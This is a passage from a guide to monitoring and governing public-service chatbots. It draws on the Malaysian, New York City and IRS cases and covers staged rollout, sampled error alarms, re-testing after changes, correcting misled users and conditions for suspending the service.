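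Malaysia's government withdrew its MyGOV chatbot in August 2025, on the day journalists found mistakes in its answers, such as describing a senior official as a famous Filipino actor and model. A year later, Wong (2026) reported in *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong* that the chatbot had returned and still made errors. It is unclear whether either version used retrieval.

#### New York City

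New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. The city said the chatbot drew on the city's business web pages, so it probably used retrieval. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling people to break the law. For instance, it said that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The city added warnings but left the chatbot online. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down.

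#### The American tax agency

*Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), found failures in how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) monitored its chatbot for questions about unpaid tax. The chatbot gives prewritten replies and uses no generative AI, so its errors are not evidence about RAG, but a public body could easily repeat the monitoring failures.

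The IRS had expanded the chatbot and a linked service, in which staff answer by text, without assessing whether they worked. It had no performance measures, and its data were unreliable. One report showed a member of staff handling 603 conversations at once, although the system allowed only three. The software probably counted conversations as continuing after staff had finished them. Another set of reports contained 22,628 more outcome codes than conversations, because staff could choose several codes or none. Managers knew the totals did not match but had not found out why.

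At the end of each session, the chatbot asked whether the information had helped, then thanked users and told them the IRS was collecting their replies to improve the service. When the auditors asked for the results, officials said they did not collect or review them.

In their own tests, the auditors followed 206 routes through the chatbot's menus and found that 29 led to a poor response, such as a broken link. They also typed in 53 search terms. For 44 of them, the chatbot failed to recognise the term or gave an inadequate reply, and sometimes it returned computer code. The Spanish version had no search box. These tests needed little technology, and any IRS employee could have found the same faults by using the service for a few days.

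### Widening access in stages

A good first stage is small enough for experts to read every answer. The 641 people in GOV.UK's app pilot asked about 95 questions a day in total. At three minutes per answer, one person could have read them all in under five hours a day. Reading every answer reveals kinds of error that nobody thought to test for, and it lets the team count serious errors instead of estimating them.

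The soft launch brought in about 300 questions a day. According to Trendall, the government says some of its call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and the chatbot could handle up to half the queries. If the chatbot received 50,000 in-scope questions a day and matched the pilot's answer rate and accuracy, it would give about 4,400 inaccurate answers daily. An institution that expands the service in steps, for example by doubling the number of users each month, can stop before a fault affects that many people.

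Each step should also introduce only one kind of change. If a housing benefit service opens to a new region, adds a second language and changes its model in the same week, nobody will know which change caused a rise in errors.

### Reviewing answers and setting alarms

Once there are too many answers to read them all, experts should mark a random sample every week. Suppose about 10% of the housing benefit system's answers are normally wrong, and experts mark 100 a week. The number of wrong answers will vary by chance, so the team sets an alarm to go off at 17 or more. If nothing has changed, the alarm will go off in about 2% of weeks, or about once a year. If a bad update doubles the error rate to 20%, the alarm has an 81% chance of going off in the first week.

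The same alarm often misses smaller changes. If the error rate rises to 13%, it will go off in only about one week in seven. The team should therefore also check the total over several months, which will reveal a slow decline.

A random sample can also miss the errors a public body should fear most. Suppose the income limit changes and the system keeps giving the old one. If 2% of questions are about the limit, the overall error rate rises only from 10% to 11.8%, and a weekly sample will contain about two affected answers. To catch such errors, the team can write a few dozen questions with short, definite answers, such as the limit, the deadline and the form number, and have a program submit them to the system every morning. If the system gives anything other than 30,000 for the limit, the program alerts the person on duty.

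GDS also uses software to check live answers and flag possible problems for people to review. This helps catch rude or dangerous content and obvious contradictions, but software that misses omissions during development will miss them in the live service too. The team should keep flagged answers separate from the random sample so that they don't distort the error rate.

The third source is users. Each answer can have a button for reporting a mistake, with a text box, because staff can't tell what was wrong from a "not helpful" rating alone. Staff should read every report within a fixed time and tell the user what they found. They should pay particular attention to reports from advice charities and call centre workers, who see what happens after someone acts on an answer. A fall in the number of reports may mean that the answers have improved or that the button has stopped working, so staff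 should occasionally send a test report and check that it arrives.

The IRS case is a reason to check the other figures too. Once a month, someone can take 20 conversations from the logs and check whether the dashboard counted them correctly.

### Re-testing after every change

The accuracy figure from the pilot applies to one combination of model, prompt and corpus. GOV.UK Chat has used models from two companies since 2023, and the GOV.UK pages it draws on change daily. A team cannot run every test after every edit, so it should choose tests based on what has changed.

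| What changed | What to test |
|---|---|
| A page | The test questions linked to that page, and whether the old figure still appears anywhere |
| The prompt or a safety filter | The full development set, including questions that the system should decline |
| The embedding model, retriever or way of splitting pages | Whether the system finds every passage each question needs, then the full development set |
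| The language model | All of the above, the final test set, each language, attempts to jailbreak the system and how well its confidence matches its accuracy |

The team can test every change except page edits before users see it, then release the new version to a small share of users before everyone else. GOV.UK's page edits go straight to the index, so the team has to run the linked questions immediately after each edit. If the page shows the new limit of 32,000 but the system still answers 30,000, an editor learns of it within minutes.

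Suppliers can change a model too. The transparency record for GOV.UK Chat lists an exact, dated version of Claude, which makes an unannounced change less likely. A contract should guarantee a fixed version and several months' notice before the supplier withdraws it, because a full re-test takes time. The daily questions may also reveal an unannounced change.

Fixing one error can cause others. GDS writes that it cannot make special fixes for particular questions, because the chatbot covers so many topics that every improvement has to work in general. This is a reasonable way to design the system, but a general improvement might take weeks, and people will keep asking about gifts of property in the meantime. A service therefore also needs a way to turn off the chatbot's answers on a single topic and show staff-written text instead.

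### Reaching people who got a wrong answer

Correcting the system doesn't help people it has already misled. Suppose an expert discovers on 20 April that the housing benefit system has given the old limit of 25,000 since 1 April. The team first stops the system from answering questions on that topic or corrects the page. It then searches the logs for every answer given between those dates that used the outdated passage or contained the figure 25,000. The team searches for the passage too because some answers may have said "you earn too much to claim" without mentioning a number.

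The next step is to tell those people. Users of the GOV.UK app sign in with an account, so a service like it could email them a correction or show it when they next open the app. None of GDS's write-ups of the chatbot describes such a process. If people can use a website without signing in, its operator has no way to contact them individually by default. The operator can invite them to leave an email address for corrections, publish a list of known errors with dates, and tell call centre staff what to ask callers.

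The message should state the wrong answer, the right one and what the person can do now, such as making a late claim that the agency will treat as on time. The person can also use it as evidence if they later have to explain why they missed a deadline. LITRG advises people to take screenshots of the chatbot's answers. They shouldn't have to, because the agency has the logs and should supply a copy when someone asks.

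### When to suspend the service

Before launch, the team should write down the conditions for suspending the service, while nobody's reputation depends on keeping it running. These conditions would suit the housing benefit service.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| Experts confirm a wrong answer about eligibility, a deadline or a repayment | Turn off that topic the same day and show text written by staff |
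| The weekly sample contains 17 or more wrong answers | Stop adding users and return to the previous version if something has changed |
| The alarm goes off again within a month and nobody knows why | Suspend the service |
| The system reveals personal data, or someone has tampered with a document | Suspend the service immediately and preserve the logs |
| Logging fails, or nobody has reviewed answers for two weeks | Suspend the service until both resume |

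The last condition applies even though the answers might be good, because nobody can know whether they are without logs or reviews. The IRS made its text service permanent while its figures had this gap.

Somebody must always be on duty who can turn off the service without asking permission. Malaysia's officials acted within a day, while New York's chatbot stayed online long after journalists had published its errors. While the service is suspended, its page should show the phone number and links to the most requested guidance. Before the service returns, it should pass the same tests as a new one, plus questions based on whatever caused the suspension.
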